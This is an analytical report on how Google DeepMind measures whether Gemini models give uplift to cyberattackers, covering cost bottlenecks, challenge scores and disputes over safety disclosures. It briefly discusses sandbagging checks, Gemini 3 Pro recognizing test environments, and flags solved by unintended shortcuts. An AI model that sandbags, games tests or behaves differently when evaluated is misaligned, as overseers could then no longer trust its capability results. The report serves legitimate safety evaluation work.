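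The paper incorrectly describes these percentages as averages over only the attacks in which the stage was a bottleneck. A bottleneck takes at least 10% by definition, so no such average could be 3.2%. The seven figures add up to 98.3%, which suggests they are averages over all thirteen attacks. If so, weaponization took roughly half of the resources in the nine attacks where it was a bottleneck.

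The low figure for exploitation is less surprising given that writing an exploit falls under weaponization. The counts in the last column add up to 34, so attacks had between two and three bottlenecks on average. Bottlenecks were spread more evenly across the stages in the major data breaches than in other attacks.

### Why help at one stage saves so little

Suppose an attack costs $1 million, divided among the stages as in the first column of this table. All the figures are invented.

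| Stage | No AI | 90% saved on exploitation | 90% saved on the three costliest stages | 90% saved everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | $150,000 | $150,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Weaponization | $200,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Delivery | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Exploitation | $300,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Installation | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $5,000 |
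| Command and control | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 | $8,000 |
| Actions on objectives | $120,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 | $12,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,000,000** | **$730,000** | **$415,000** | **$100,000** |

Exploitation is the most expensive stage, at 30% of the total cost. A model that cuts the cost of this stage by 90% makes the whole attack only 27% cheaper (0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27). Cutting the three most expensive stages by 90% each lowers the total by a little under 60%. The tenfold reduction in Google's 2025 definition requires a 90% saving at every stage.

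In general, if stage i takes a share s_i of the cost and AI saves a fraction r_i of it, then

total saving = s_1r_1 + s_2r_2 + … + s_7r_7

and a tenfold reduction requires the sum to reach 0.9. A stage that AI does not help with at all sets a limit for the whole attack. If that stage takes 20% of the cost, the attack can never become more than five times cheaper, even if everything else is free. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, which explains why speeding up one part of a program often disappoints. A single stage that takes more than 10% of the cost and gets no help from AI is enough to rule out a tenfold cut, so the 10% line for bottlenecks fits Google's definition rather well.

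The expert averages lead to the same conclusion. If weaponization were free, the average attack would still cost about 65% as much as before. If reconnaissance were also free, it would cost about 45%, and if the final stage were free too, about 28%. The total would fall to around a tenth only if delivery and exploitation were free as well.

This arithmetic is reassuring about attackers who could already manage every stage, but much less reassuring about beginners. Someone who cannot write an exploit, or pay someone else to write it, cannot carry out the attack. A model that supplies the exploit makes the attack possible, even if an expert would value that help at a fifth of the total cost. The survey could not capture this because its hypothetical attacker was a Google professional. That choice fits version 2.0 of the framework, which focuses on well-resourced attackers.

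### Who wrote the 50 challenges

DeepMind tested models on the bottlenecks with 50 challenges, the first version of what Google later called its key skills benchmark. The paper's abstract originally presented the challenges as new, as though the authors had developed them. In the final version, the abstract says that the authors "identified and utilized externally developed" evaluations. The introduction names the source as Pattern Labs, an outside company.

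The correction is incomplete, because a later passage of the final version still says that DeepMind partnered with Pattern Labs "to develop 50 bespoke challenges", which sounds like a joint project. DeepMind's announcement of the work, *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025), says simply that "we created" the benchmark.

The origin of the challenges affects how well they fit the framework. If Pattern Labs wrote them to order after the bottleneck analysis, they should closely match the stages it identified as bottlenecks, but if DeepMind picked them from an existing collection, the match was limited by what the collection contained. Outside authorship is also an advantage because it means that Gemini's developers did not write the challenges used to test it. The different accounts do not cast doubt on the set's main technical benefit, which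 is that the challenges are private. A model is therefore unlikely to have seen their solutions in training, as may have happened with the public InterCode-CTF tasks.

The challenges come in three types. In the first, the model must find and exploit a flaw in a single service or machine. In the second, it must complete a task without setting off detection software. In the third, it pursues a broader goal in a simulated network, so it has to explore, write code and adapt its plan. The last two types add to the older suites, which contained little that resembled hiding from a defender.

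It is harder to judge how well the challenges match the bottlenecks. The paper lists 32 representative techniques that the challenges cover, sorted by stage. Exploitation has eight, more than any other stage, though it accounted for only 8.3% of resources in the survey. Weaponization has four, one of which, the use of valid accounts, has little to do with building a weapon. These counts are a rough guide because one challenge can cover several techniques, but the set seems to lean towards the skills that capture-the-flag designers have long preferred to test.

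### What Gemini 2.0 Flash solved

DeepMind tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is smaller and faster than the Pro models in the same family. For each challenge, the test harness gave the model a goal, a description of the environment and instructions for its tools. The model then had 30 turns, each allowing one shell command. A run counted as a success if the flag appeared anywhere in the model's commands, the computer's output or the model's own text. This was less strict than the InterCode setup, where agents also had to submit the flag.

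The model solved 11 of the 50 challenges. Experts had sorted them into four levels of difficulty:

| Difficulty | What it demands | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman | Following basic instructions | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | Exploiting a common flaw in a new setting | 4 of 8 |
| Medium | Several steps, such as combining two exploits | 4 of 28 |
| Hard | Several insights and difficult programming, a challenge even for experienced practitioners | 1 of 12 |

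The success rate by skill was 40% for operational security (avoiding detection and hiding who is responsible), 30% for malware development, 11.11% for gathering information and 6.25% for exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues give only the percentages, but if each challenge belongs to one skill, the only counts that match them and total 11 solved out of 50 are 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16, respectively.

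These numbers are so small that one more success in information gathering would have doubled the score for that skill. The gap between operational security and exploitation is probably not due to luck alone, because if the model were equally good at both, a gap at least this large in favor of operational security would occur about 3% of the time. But the operational security challenges may have been easier. The paper does not break down the results for each skill by difficulty, so they don't show whether the gap comes from the model's ability or from easier challenges.

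They suggest that evasion challenges depend less on getting a long series of commands exactly right. Gemini 2.0 Flash was bad at this. It used the wrong options or made up ones that did not exist, and one such error can ruin a task with many steps. It also fell back on generic strategies and got stuck trying small variations of something that had already failed. Gemini 1.0 had shown the same weakness in planning a year earlier.

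The authors concluded that the model lacked the skills to give attackers "breakthrough capabilities", and that current AI mostly helps them work faster and on a larger scale. The model solved 5 of the 40 medium and hard challenges, which supports the first conclusion reasonably well. In the announcement, Flynn and colleagues wrote a little more cautiously that present models were unlikely to enable breakthroughs "in isolation". That leaves out a model working with a competent human, which DeepMind did not test here.

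The second part, about speed and scale, has less support from the tests. The authors proposed measuring how quickly a model finishes compared with a person, how much expertise its user still needs, and whether the model can repeat a task against many targets. But they report only success rates. Their claims about speed and scale seem to rest mostly on the record of attackers using Gemini for research and routine coding.

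They also found that earlier evaluations had neglected evasion and persistence (keeping long-term access to a compromised system). The model did best in these areas, so the researchers highlighted both as underestimated threats. By their own cost figures, though, the areas seem minor. They associate these skills mainly with installation and command and control, which together took less than 10% of an average attack's resources, so eliminating those costs would make the attack at most about 10% cheaper.

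A crude way to combine the two halves of the paper is to assume that a model reduces each stage's cost by the fraction of relevant challenges it solves. This estimate matches malware development with weaponization, operational security with installation and command and control, and the other two skills with the stages of similar name. The average attack then becomes about 17% cheaper, far short of a tenfold reduction. The assumption is shaky, since a model that fails a challenge may still save a human some work, and a model that solves one may need an expert to set it up. Still, the gap is so wide that a better assumption would be unlikely to close it for this model.

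### Doubts about the cost estimates

The estimates come from ten people at one company, and six of the thirteen attacks had only one estimator. The researchers acknowledge that such costs are subjective and depend on context. They therefore asked for ranges, let experts correct one another and relied on relative costs, which are probably more trustworthy than dollar amounts. An expert who overestimates every cost by half will still get each stage's share of the total right. But someone who has spent a career writing exploits may misjudge how hard it is to research a victim, and that error would distort the shares.

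The thirteen attacks also match the basket poorly. They were chosen for their extreme harm, and most are famous cases of espionage, sabotage or mass data theft. None is mainly a denial-of-service attack, so the cost estimates for each stage of such an attack are based on the qualitative lists from Mandiant's records.

Past attacks may also be a poor guide to attacks that use AI. People designed those past attacks around human limits, such as the number of emails a team can write or the number of machines it can watch at once. Someone with thousands of AI assistants running nonstop might attack quite differently. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt, and they promise to update the basket, the bottlenecks and the tests as new evidence comes in. Updating them is the right response, but updates based on observed attacks will always lag behind the attackers.

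Measures of consumer prices have a similar problem. When beef becomes expensive, people buy chicken, so a fixed basket of goods overstates how much their cost of living has risen. Likewise, if AI makes phishing ten times cheaper and leaves zero-day attacks as expensive as before, criminals will do more phishing. The average cost of the original mix of attacks will then understate how much cheaper it has become to do harm.

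The most serious problem is that expected harm depends on more than cost. In another invented example, an attack costs $100,000 per attempt and works one time in ten, so each success costs $1 million on average. Suppose a model doesn't lower the cost of an attempt but helps the attacker evade detection, so that four attempts in ten succeed. The average cost per success, which is what matters to the attacker, falls to $250,000, but a table of costs per stage would show no change. The framework does include a model's success rate among its measures of cost reduction, but the survey's cost shares leave it out.

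*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes a broader approach, combining the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that all the necessary steps succeed, and the damage from a successful attack for each type of attack. Experts estimate these quantities first for attackers who use little or no AI, and then for attackers with a model that has achieved certain benchmark scores. A computer repeatedly draws a value for each quantity from an expert's range and calculates the risk, which produces a spread of possible outcomes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the same procedure for AI risks in general.

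This broader approach comes closer to the expected harm in Google's current definition of the cyber level. It also covers cheap attacks on many victims, which a survey of thirteen spectacular cases could easily miss. An extra 10,000 break-ins at small firms, at $20,000 each, would do $200 million of damage even if none of them were sophisticated. But it needs even more guesses than DeepMind's approach, including how many people would take up cybercrime if it were easier. Its main advantage is that it shows the uncertainty hidden by a single percentage per stage.

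The framework may work better as a guide for defenders, a purpose DeepMind stresses throughout the paper. A security team can use it to see which stages AI is making cheaper, rehearse AI-assisted attacks at those stages, and measure a defense by the cost it adds for the attacker. SecurityWeek described the principle as finding the challenges that AI still cannot solve, concentrating defenses there, and watching for models to become able to solve them. This is good advice by the logic of the cost table, because one stage that stays expensive keeps the whole attack expensive. Defenders can follow it without knowing each stage's exact share of the cost.

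### How other developers define the danger

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report recommends much the same approach. It advises developers to map the steps of an attack, identify which ones hold attackers back, and run "bottleneck assessments" to see if a model removes those obstacles. Its warning signs are help with planning an attack, discovering a zero-day exploit, developing complex malware, and gaining extra privileges inside a system, as well as autonomous attacks on well-defended targets. For each, the question is whether the model does significantly better than other available resources.

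DeepMind's 50 challenges don't measure how much a model adds to what attackers can already do with existing tools. Solving a challenge shows that the model has a skill, but an attacker gains nothing from it if a free hacking tool would do the same job in a minute. The most direct way to measure the difference is a controlled trial in which some participants work with the model and others with a search engine or existing tools. The Frontier Model Forum includes such trials among its evaluation methods. They are slower and more expensive than automated challenges, which is probably why developers rely so heavily on the challenges.

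The Forum also found that its members roughly agree on which abilities are dangerous. Their thresholds usually describe either helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or completing an attack from start to finish without a human. Google's 2024 framework had a level for each, but its current wording mentions neither.

The other companies' definitions, as the Frontier Model Forum recorded them in January 2026, are more concrete. Amazon describes a moderately skilled attacker, with about an undergraduate's knowledge of offensive security, who could use the model to find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. One of Meta's thresholds is the automated takeover of a corporate network protected by best practices, such as installing every security update. OpenAI's "high" level covers a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations,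 for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets.

Testers can build a network like the one in Meta's definition and see whether a model breaks in. Google's definition does not specify an attacker, target or technique, so its evaluators have to choose all three before testing. But it can also cover dangers that the narrower definitions exclude. For example, most companies' thresholds focus on beginners, while Google's might include a model that made expert attackers much more effective. The Forum notes that the frameworks generally do not discuss highly skilled, well-resourced groups, even though these may be able to do the greatest harm.

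It also leaves open whether developers should worry more about slightly helping many novices or greatly helping one actor with a single enormous attack, and the 50 challenges cannot settle that question. The Forum does not say how much evidence is enough to conclude that a model has crossed a threshold. It only advises developers to combine several kinds of evaluation, because no single result is likely to be decisive.

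## Gemini 2.5 Pro reaches the alert threshold

Gemini 2.0 Flash had solved 11 of DeepMind's 50 cyber challenges. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in March 2025, solved about twice as many and became the first Gemini model to reach the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1. Google concluded that the model still fell short of the level itself, but published little of its reasoning. It published the scores a month after releasing the model, and critics accused it of breaking promises to governments.

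### Scores from March to August 2025

Google revised Gemini 2.5 Pro several times in its first months and labels the versions by date, so 03-25 is the March 25 version. In August it added Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before answering. Google tested these models on DeepMind's challenges, which it later called the key skills benchmark, and usually also on the older capture-the-flag suites.

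| Model | Key skills, easy | Key skills, medium | Key skills, hard | InterCode-CTF | In-house suite | Hack The Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Pro, March (03-25) | 6 of 8 | 11 of 28 | 4 of 12 | 75 of 76 | 10 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| 2.5 Pro, May (05-06) | 5 of 8 | 13 of 28 | 4 of 12 | – | – | – |
| 2.5 Pro, June (up to 06-05) | 7 of 8 | 14 of 28 | 6 of 12 | 74 of 76 | 11 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| 2.5 Deep Think, August | 6 of 8 | 17 of 28 | 4 of 12 | 73 of 76 | 13 of 13 | 3 of 13 |

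The March and May counts come from a model card that Google updated on May 9. A model card describes how a developer built and tested a model. The dashes mark cyber tests that Google did not repeat for the May version. The June counts come from the technical report *Gemini 2.5*, and the August counts come from Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025).

The March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 21 of 48 key skills challenges, while Gemini 2.0 Flash had solved 9. Part of the gap is due to Flash's smaller size and changes to the harness. The key skills counts add up to 48 challenges instead of 50, probably because Google left out the two "strawman" challenges.

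Differences of one or two challenges mean little. On InterCode-CTF, the count fell from 75 to 74 to 73 as the models improved, which is not a sign that Deep Think was worse at hacking than the March version. The steady rise from 11 to 17 on the medium challenges and Deep Think's completion of the in-house suite, a first for a Gemini model, are more convincing evidence of improvement.

Google's summary of the June results covers only Pro. Google wrote that the Gemini 2.5 models as a group had improved on the 2.0 models at all three difficulty levels, but it gave no separate conclusion for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. No outside group had tested the Flash models for safety.

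### How 4 of 12 became 6 of 12

The hard challenges matter most for the threshold decision, and Google's documents are not quite consistent about them. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 4 of 12 in the May card and 6 of 12 in the June report. Deep Think, a stronger model, solved 4. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published that November, lists a score of 6 of 12 for "Gemini 2.5 models".

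The rise from 4 to 6 may reflect a better model, because the June report covers a newer version. It may also reflect more attempts. In June, Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro between 30 and 50 attempts at each key skills challenge, but it did not report the number of attempts for the cyber tests in the May card. In the Deep Think card, Google also treated the May and June versions of Pro as one family, with 50 attempts for each version. Google did not explain how it combined their results. If it counted a challenge as solved when either version solved it, a challenge that each version solves in 2% of attempts would have an 87% chance of counting as solved, compared with 64% for one version alone.

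Deep Think's score of 4 shouldn't be read as a decline from 6, because Google made a few challenges more realistic after the June report. The changes also made those challenges harder and lowered the scores of older models. On the revised set, Deep Think did better overall than the Pro models.

The November figure matches the one from June, although the challenges had changed in between. Google may have reused the June result. In that case it compared Gemini 3 Pro on the harder versions with older models on the easier ones, and so understated the progress between them. It may instead have run the Gemini 2.5 models again. By November the harness let models search the web, and Google allowed up to 200 attempts on some challenges. Either change could have raised a score of 4 back to 6. Or Google may have counted every challenge that either Pro or Deep Think solved. A chart in the November report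 compares the models "on the current suite", which suggests new runs, but Google did not say so.

Six of 12 is therefore a fair measure of the Gemini 2.5 family's best performance, but it doesn't reliably indicate how often any one model would succeed.

### What set off the alert

The alert was a warning about future models. Google explained in the May card that the safety buffer below a critical capability level depends on "approximate continuity", the assumption that abilities grow without very large sudden jumps. On that assumption, the results for Gemini 2.0 had made Google confident that Gemini 2.5 would stay below the level. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro did not give Google the same confidence about later models, and Google thought revisions "in the next few months" could produce a model at the level.

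Google based the warning on the key skills benchmark, which tests researching targets, building tools, using existing tools and staying hidden. Google uses the benchmark as a stand-in for uplift, reasoning that a model able to do even part of the work in these challenges could reduce the resources an attacker needs. The older suites were by then either too easy or too hard to provide much evidence.

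The published scores don't show how narrowly Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold. The threshold must lie between the results of the Gemini 2.0 models and the 21 of 48 challenges that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved in March. Google disclosed more about its tests of AI research ability. *Gemini 2.5* explains that the alert threshold for those tests is a specific average score on a public set of tasks, which Google set above human performance because it expected such short tasks to be unusually easy for AI. Nobody outside Google can tell whether the cyber threshold is similarly demanding.

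### Why Google judged that the model fell short

At the time, Cyber Uplift Level 1 required a model to cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached this level, mainly because it still failed most of the hard challenges, which Google considers representative of real attacks. The model had improved on several phases of an attack, but its abilities remained "limited".

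A rough calculation supports Google's verdict. It assumes that a model reduces the cost of an attack by the fraction of hard challenges it solves. Solving 4 of 12 would then cut the cost by a third, and solving 6 would halve it. A tenfold reduction would require solving about 11. The assumption is as shaky as it was for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but halving the cost is so far from a tenfold reduction that the verdict was probably right anyway.

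Google's argument had become weaker by June. In the May card, Google wrote that the model struggled with "most" of the hard challenges. That was no longer true once the score reached 6 of 12, and *Gemini 2.5* says "many" instead. Google also described the model's aptitude at these challenges as "surprisingly high", but its conclusion stayed the same. Better scores don't necessarily require a different conclusion, but readers cannot tell what score would have led Google to change it.

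The framework of early 2025 also had a level for automated attacks, Cyber Autonomy Level 1, and Google's reasoning about it seems weaker. That level concerned organizations with a "limited security posture", which an attacker can often break into without expert skill. Google argued that Deep Think had not reached it because the model still struggled with the hardest challenges, which are at the level of an experienced professional. But Deep Think had solved every challenge in the in-house suite, which Google rates at the level of a graduate student, and breaking into a small firm with poor security may not require anything harder. Failing at expert tasks is good evidence that a model cannot automate attacks on well-defended targets, but much weaker evidence that it cannot do so on badly defended ones. Google dropped the autonomy level the next month.

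### What the public record leaves out

Outsiders can check the number of challenges each model solved, the approximate number of attempts in the June and August tests, the tools the harness provided and the wording of the levels, but this information is not enough to reproduce the decision.

In the Deep Think card, Google explained that cybersecurity experts review the scores and the logs of individual attempts after the tests, then decide whether the model has reached the level. This is sensible because a log can show whether a failed attempt was one command away from success or nowhere near it. But Google did not say how many experts took part, whether any came from outside the company, or whether they disagreed. It also did not publish any estimate they made of how much Gemini 2.5 Pro reduces the cost of an attack, although the level was defined by that reduction.

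For biological and similar weapons, Google reported in the same card that eight internal and seven external experts had tried out specific attack scenarios. It then surveyed them on how much more likely an attacker would be to succeed with the model, and how much time the model would save. Google could not initially rule out that Deep Think had reached the level in that area. It reported no such survey or doubt for cyber. In the November report, it repeated that the Gemini 2.5 models had reached the alert threshold but not the level.

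Outside testers provided a partial check. According to *Gemini 2.5*, independent groups had several weeks to test the May version of Pro and could turn its safety filters down or off. The cyber testers built simulated company networks with realistic flaws, active defenses and misleading data. They examined whether the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities, deceive people, plan attacks and speed up the repetitive parts of an operation. These tests are closer to measuring real uplift than a capture-the-flag score is. Google reported only that Gemini 2.5 Pro was capable at cybersecurity tasks and markedly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and gave no figures. Google's own specialists rated how serious the findings were and noted whether any crossed a critical capability level, so the final judgment stayed inside the company.

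The outside groups had only interim results for Deep Think when Google published the card. They found cyber abilities similar to those of earlier models. Google's own tests used a preliminary form of the Deep Think method, with a slightly different prompt from the public version. Google did not expect the difference to matter.

### More tests and faster safeguards

Google responded to the alert by promising to test its models' cyber abilities more often and to speed up its work on safeguards.

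The record suggests that Google kept the first promise. It tested the May version of Pro even though it was only an update, ran the full set of tests for the June report, and tested Deep Think by the beginning of August. In all, Google published four sets of results for models released within a little over four months. In the June report, Google also said that no model had reached the level in the additional tests.

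The second promise is harder to check because Google has not published its cyber response plan. In May, it wrote that it had accelerated its work on safeguards and was "putting in place" the plan. By August, it said it had "deployed mitigations" for cyber, but it did not say what they were. For biological and similar threats, the Deep Think card describes measures that block dangerous answers, automated flagging of suspicious use, human review of flagged conversations, and the power to close accounts. Some of these may also have covered hacking, but Google described them only in connection with weapons.

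Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached only the alert threshold, so Google's own rules did not require it to produce a safety case showing that its new cyber safeguards worked. Whether that was acceptable depends on the judgment that the model had not reached the cyber uplift threshold itself.

### Five weeks without cyber results

The public learned all this late.

| Date in 2025 | What Google made public |
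|---|---|
| March 25 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no model card |
| April 16 | A first model card, with no cyber results |
| April 28 | A longer card, with detailed results of the dangerous-capability tests |
| May 9 | Results for the May version |
| June 17 | The technical report |
| August 1 | The Deep Think card |

The cyber finding became public on April 28, 34 days after the release. In the first model card, Google said it had carried out Frontier Safety Framework evaluations and promised a report on dangerous capabilities "soon", but gave no indication that the model had reached the cyber alert threshold.

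Criticism began in the week of the release. *Google breaks its promises*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, pointed out that Google's announcement never used the word "safety". It also quoted a pledge that Google and other companies had made at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on all significant new models more powerful than the existing ones. Those reports were to include tests of dangerous capabilities, as far as a company could responsibly disclose them. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) recounted that Google had made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct in October 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

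Google's explanations changed over the following weeks. On April 2 a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the company had tested the model before release and documentation was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that the model had no model card because the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a card once it had gathered feedback and launched the finished product. But as TIME noted, Google had by then opened the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

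Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the first card "meager". He said Google might not have finished its safety tests, or it might have finished them but now be holding back results until a model's full release. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, also reported Google's response that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

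In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter from the activist group PauseAI UK to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The letter, *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), accuses the company of failing to honor the commitments it made in Seoul. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* bases the case on two of those commitments. Google had promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in the assessment.

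Google has a reasonable defense if the only question is when it published. The passages its critics quote from the White House and Seoul pledges contain no deadline, and a company that must publish on launch day may rush its tests. But a safety report is most useful when people are deciding whether to use a model, and few readers of these pledges would have expected to wait for one until after hundreds of millions of people had access.

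It is less clear whether Google finished its cyber tests before the release. In April, the spokesperson mentioned "development" and "assurance" evaluations, but not the Frontier Safety Framework tests. In the first card, Google listed those tests among the ones held "prior to release", which could mean the March launch or the "preview" launch on April 16. By May 9 it had removed the words "prior to release", though this may have been routine editing. None of the documents gives a date for the cyber tests. Google wrote that its results for Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 would not reach any critical level, so it could have relied on the older tests to release the model and still followed its own reasoning. Those tests would have been a weak basis for a promise to assess each model in advance.

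The complaint about outside testers is the strongest. In April, reporters asked Google whether the British government's AI Security Institute had examined the model, and Google did not answer. The Seoul pledge on openness about risk assessment lets companies withhold details that would increase risk or expose sensitive commercial information, but naming a government institute seems unlikely to do either. In August, Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute and with outside groups including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The institute received the model only after March 25, so its work could not have influenced the decision to release the March version.

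Google said it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that the lawmakers wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, and name its outside testers and give the dates of their work. Other companies had similar lapses. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took to publish its first card, and xAI had published none for Grok 4, released in July.

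Google's cyber reporting, once it appeared, compared well with the rest of the industry's. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a July comparison of AI developers, credits it with a high level of detail, numerical results and comparisons with other AI models. Google published Deep Think's cyber results when it released the model.

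## Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro on harder tests

Google judged that the Gemini 2.5 models were below Cyber Uplift Level 1 mainly because they failed so many of the hard challenges in its key skills benchmark. It could no longer give that reason in November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro solved all but one of those challenges. Google still concluded that the model was below the level, because it failed a harder set of challenges that simulate whole attacks. Google had also changed the definition of the level eight weeks earlier.

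### Eleven of the 12 hard challenges

For Gemini 3 Pro, Google dropped the three older capture-the-flag suites, which added little to the key skills benchmark results. It focused on the benchmark's 12 hard challenges. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of them, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models.

On two of the 11 challenges it solved, Gemini 3 Pro reached the flag by a shortcut the designers had not intended. Google's experts examined the logs and counted both as solved, because they thought the model could probably have solved them the intended way and that the shortcuts had made the work only slightly easier. Counting them is the cautious choice in a test meant to catch dangerous abilities, and real attackers take shortcuts too. Without the two, the score would be 9 of 12, which is still a clear improvement.

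The harness let the model run commands in Bash or PowerShell (the Windows counterpart), run Python programs and search the web. Before each action, the model had to summarize what it had just seen, check that its plan still made sense, and then choose one tool. This requirement addresses the weakness in planning that earlier Gemini models had shown. If the model's output was malformed, the harness returned the error and let it try again, up to five times.

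Google made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty:

| Model | Attempts per challenge |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Pro | 10 to 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 50 on hard challenges, 32 to 46 on the others |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75 |

Google wrote that Gemini 3 Pro benefited from "increased attempt budgets" compared with earlier generations. It did get more attempts than Gemini 2.0, but it got 75 to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 100, so extra attempts can't explain the jump from 6 to 11. Better tools and longer attempts might explain some of it. Only Gemini 3 Pro could search the web, use a special tool for reading long files and run Python on Windows machines, and it could take more than the 40 steps per attempt that the other models got. Google acknowledged that these differences prevent a strict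 comparison, and said it cared more about measuring its newest models accurately than about keeping the test constant. That is the right priority for a safety test, but it makes it unclear how much of the gain came from the model rather than its tools.

Web search cannot have raised Gemini 2.5's score of 6 out of 12, because those models did not have it. The score probably combines results from the May and June versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, since Google had earlier given each version 50 attempts, which add up to 100.

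Outside testers tried a slightly earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro on tasks modeled loosely on standard catalogs of attacker behavior, such as MITRE ATT&CK. They found it faster than people at some tasks, including basic reverse engineering, but worse at hard tasks than easy ones. The speed matters more, because a model that saves an attacker time provides uplift even if the attacker could have done the task alone. Google's security team considered these findings consistent with its own results, but Google published no figures and did not name the testers. A critic on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter site saw no reason to withhold the names, since known testers could at least have confirmed Google's basic account on the day of release.

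### From single steps to whole attacks

Google had expected the first 50 challenges, now called v1, to become too easy. It worked with the same outside company on a second set, v2, whose 13 challenges simulate complete attacks.

A v1 challenge tests one bottleneck, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability. In a v2 challenge, that exploit would be one of several stages. In Google's example, the attacker studies the target, exploits a vulnerability, maps the network behind it, and then exploits a second vulnerability. Each stage depends on the one before, so a model that maps the network carelessly may never find the machine it needs to attack next. A v1 challenge would have identified that machine for the model.

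Unlike v1, the new set also covers all seven types of attack that Rodriguez and colleagues identified as typical. It has 13 challenges, fewer than two per type on average, so the results provide little evidence about any one type.

A model that is good at every step of an attack may still fail most of its attempts at the whole attack. If an attack has five stages and a model gets through each one 80% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete the whole attack in about 33% of attempts (0.8^5).

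But this effect alone doesn't explain Gemini 3 Pro's result, because Google counts a challenge as solved after a single success. The next table extends the invented example to 75 attempts, the number Gemini 3 Pro had on v1.

| Chance of passing each of five stages | Whole attack in one attempt | Whole attack at least once in 75 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | Almost certain |
| 50% | 3% | 91% |
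| 30% | 0.2% | 17% |
| 20% | 0.03% | 2% |

A model that passed each stage half the time would probably solve nearly all of 13 such challenges. Even at 30% per stage, it would have about a 90% chance of solving at least one. Gemini 3 Pro solved none. Google did not say how many attempts the model had on v2 or how many stages the challenges have, so the comparison is rough. But if the testing was even roughly similar, small error rates compounding across stages are unlikely to explain the result. It seems more likely that most of the challenges had at least one stage the model could almost never pass.

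Faulty tests could also produce a score of zero. Google used Gemini to search a sample of logs for 12 kinds of failure, including made-up facts, trouble with tools and error messages from the test environment. It also ran automated checks for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly to avoid seeming dangerous) and found none. Human reviewers looked for sandbagging only in the tests of AI research and misalignment. They found several cases in which Gemini 3 Pro recognized that it was in an artificial environment, but none in which it sandbagged. Google did not say whether the sampled cyber logs included any from v2.

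### Failing one stage or all of them

The verdict "alert threshold met, CCL not reached" depends heavily on the v2 result, which Google called preliminary. Google published only one figure for that result, 0 of 13 solved "end-to-end", and did not report how far the model got in each attack.

If one model never gets past the first stage of a five-stage attack, and another reliably completes the first four but always fails at the fifth, both score zero. But a criminal who can do the fifth stage without help would benefit only from the second model. If each stage costs the same and the model's help is nearly free, that model makes the attack about five times cheaper.

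The missing information matters because the level concerns uplift. A test that only an autonomous attacker can pass would have better suited the separate level for automated attacks, which Google had abolished in September. Failing to finish an attack alone shows that the model cannot replace a skilled attacker, but it doesn't show how much work the model could save that attacker. Google had acknowledged that its older suites didn't show this either.

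In Google's defense, cybersecurity experts reviewed the results before Google decided, and they may well have considered partial progress. Google also said that it allowed a safety margin for the limits of its tests, and that if it could not rule out that a model had reached a level, it would say so and apply safeguards accordingly. But Gemini 3 Pro had solved nearly all of the v1 challenges and none of the v2 challenges, so outsiders could tell from the published scores only that its ability lay somewhere in the wide gap between the two.

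### Whether the alert threshold moved

Google's account of the alert threshold is hard to follow. In one passage, Google wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro had originally reached the threshold and that Gemini 3 Pro continued to meet it. In another, it wrote that the jump from 6 to 11 hard challenges "takes Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold", which makes little sense if 6 was already enough.

The second passage may just be loosely worded, but Google introduced the finding about Gemini 3 Pro with the words "Under the updated FSF", which suggests that it had set the threshold again. It would have had reason to, since the level itself had changed.

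This is more plausible because the alert threshold for biological, chemical and similar weapons almost certainly rose. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached that threshold in August, but Gemini 3 Pro did not in November, even though it did significantly better on one set of biology tests and about the same on a virology test. Google explained that the updated framework was "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

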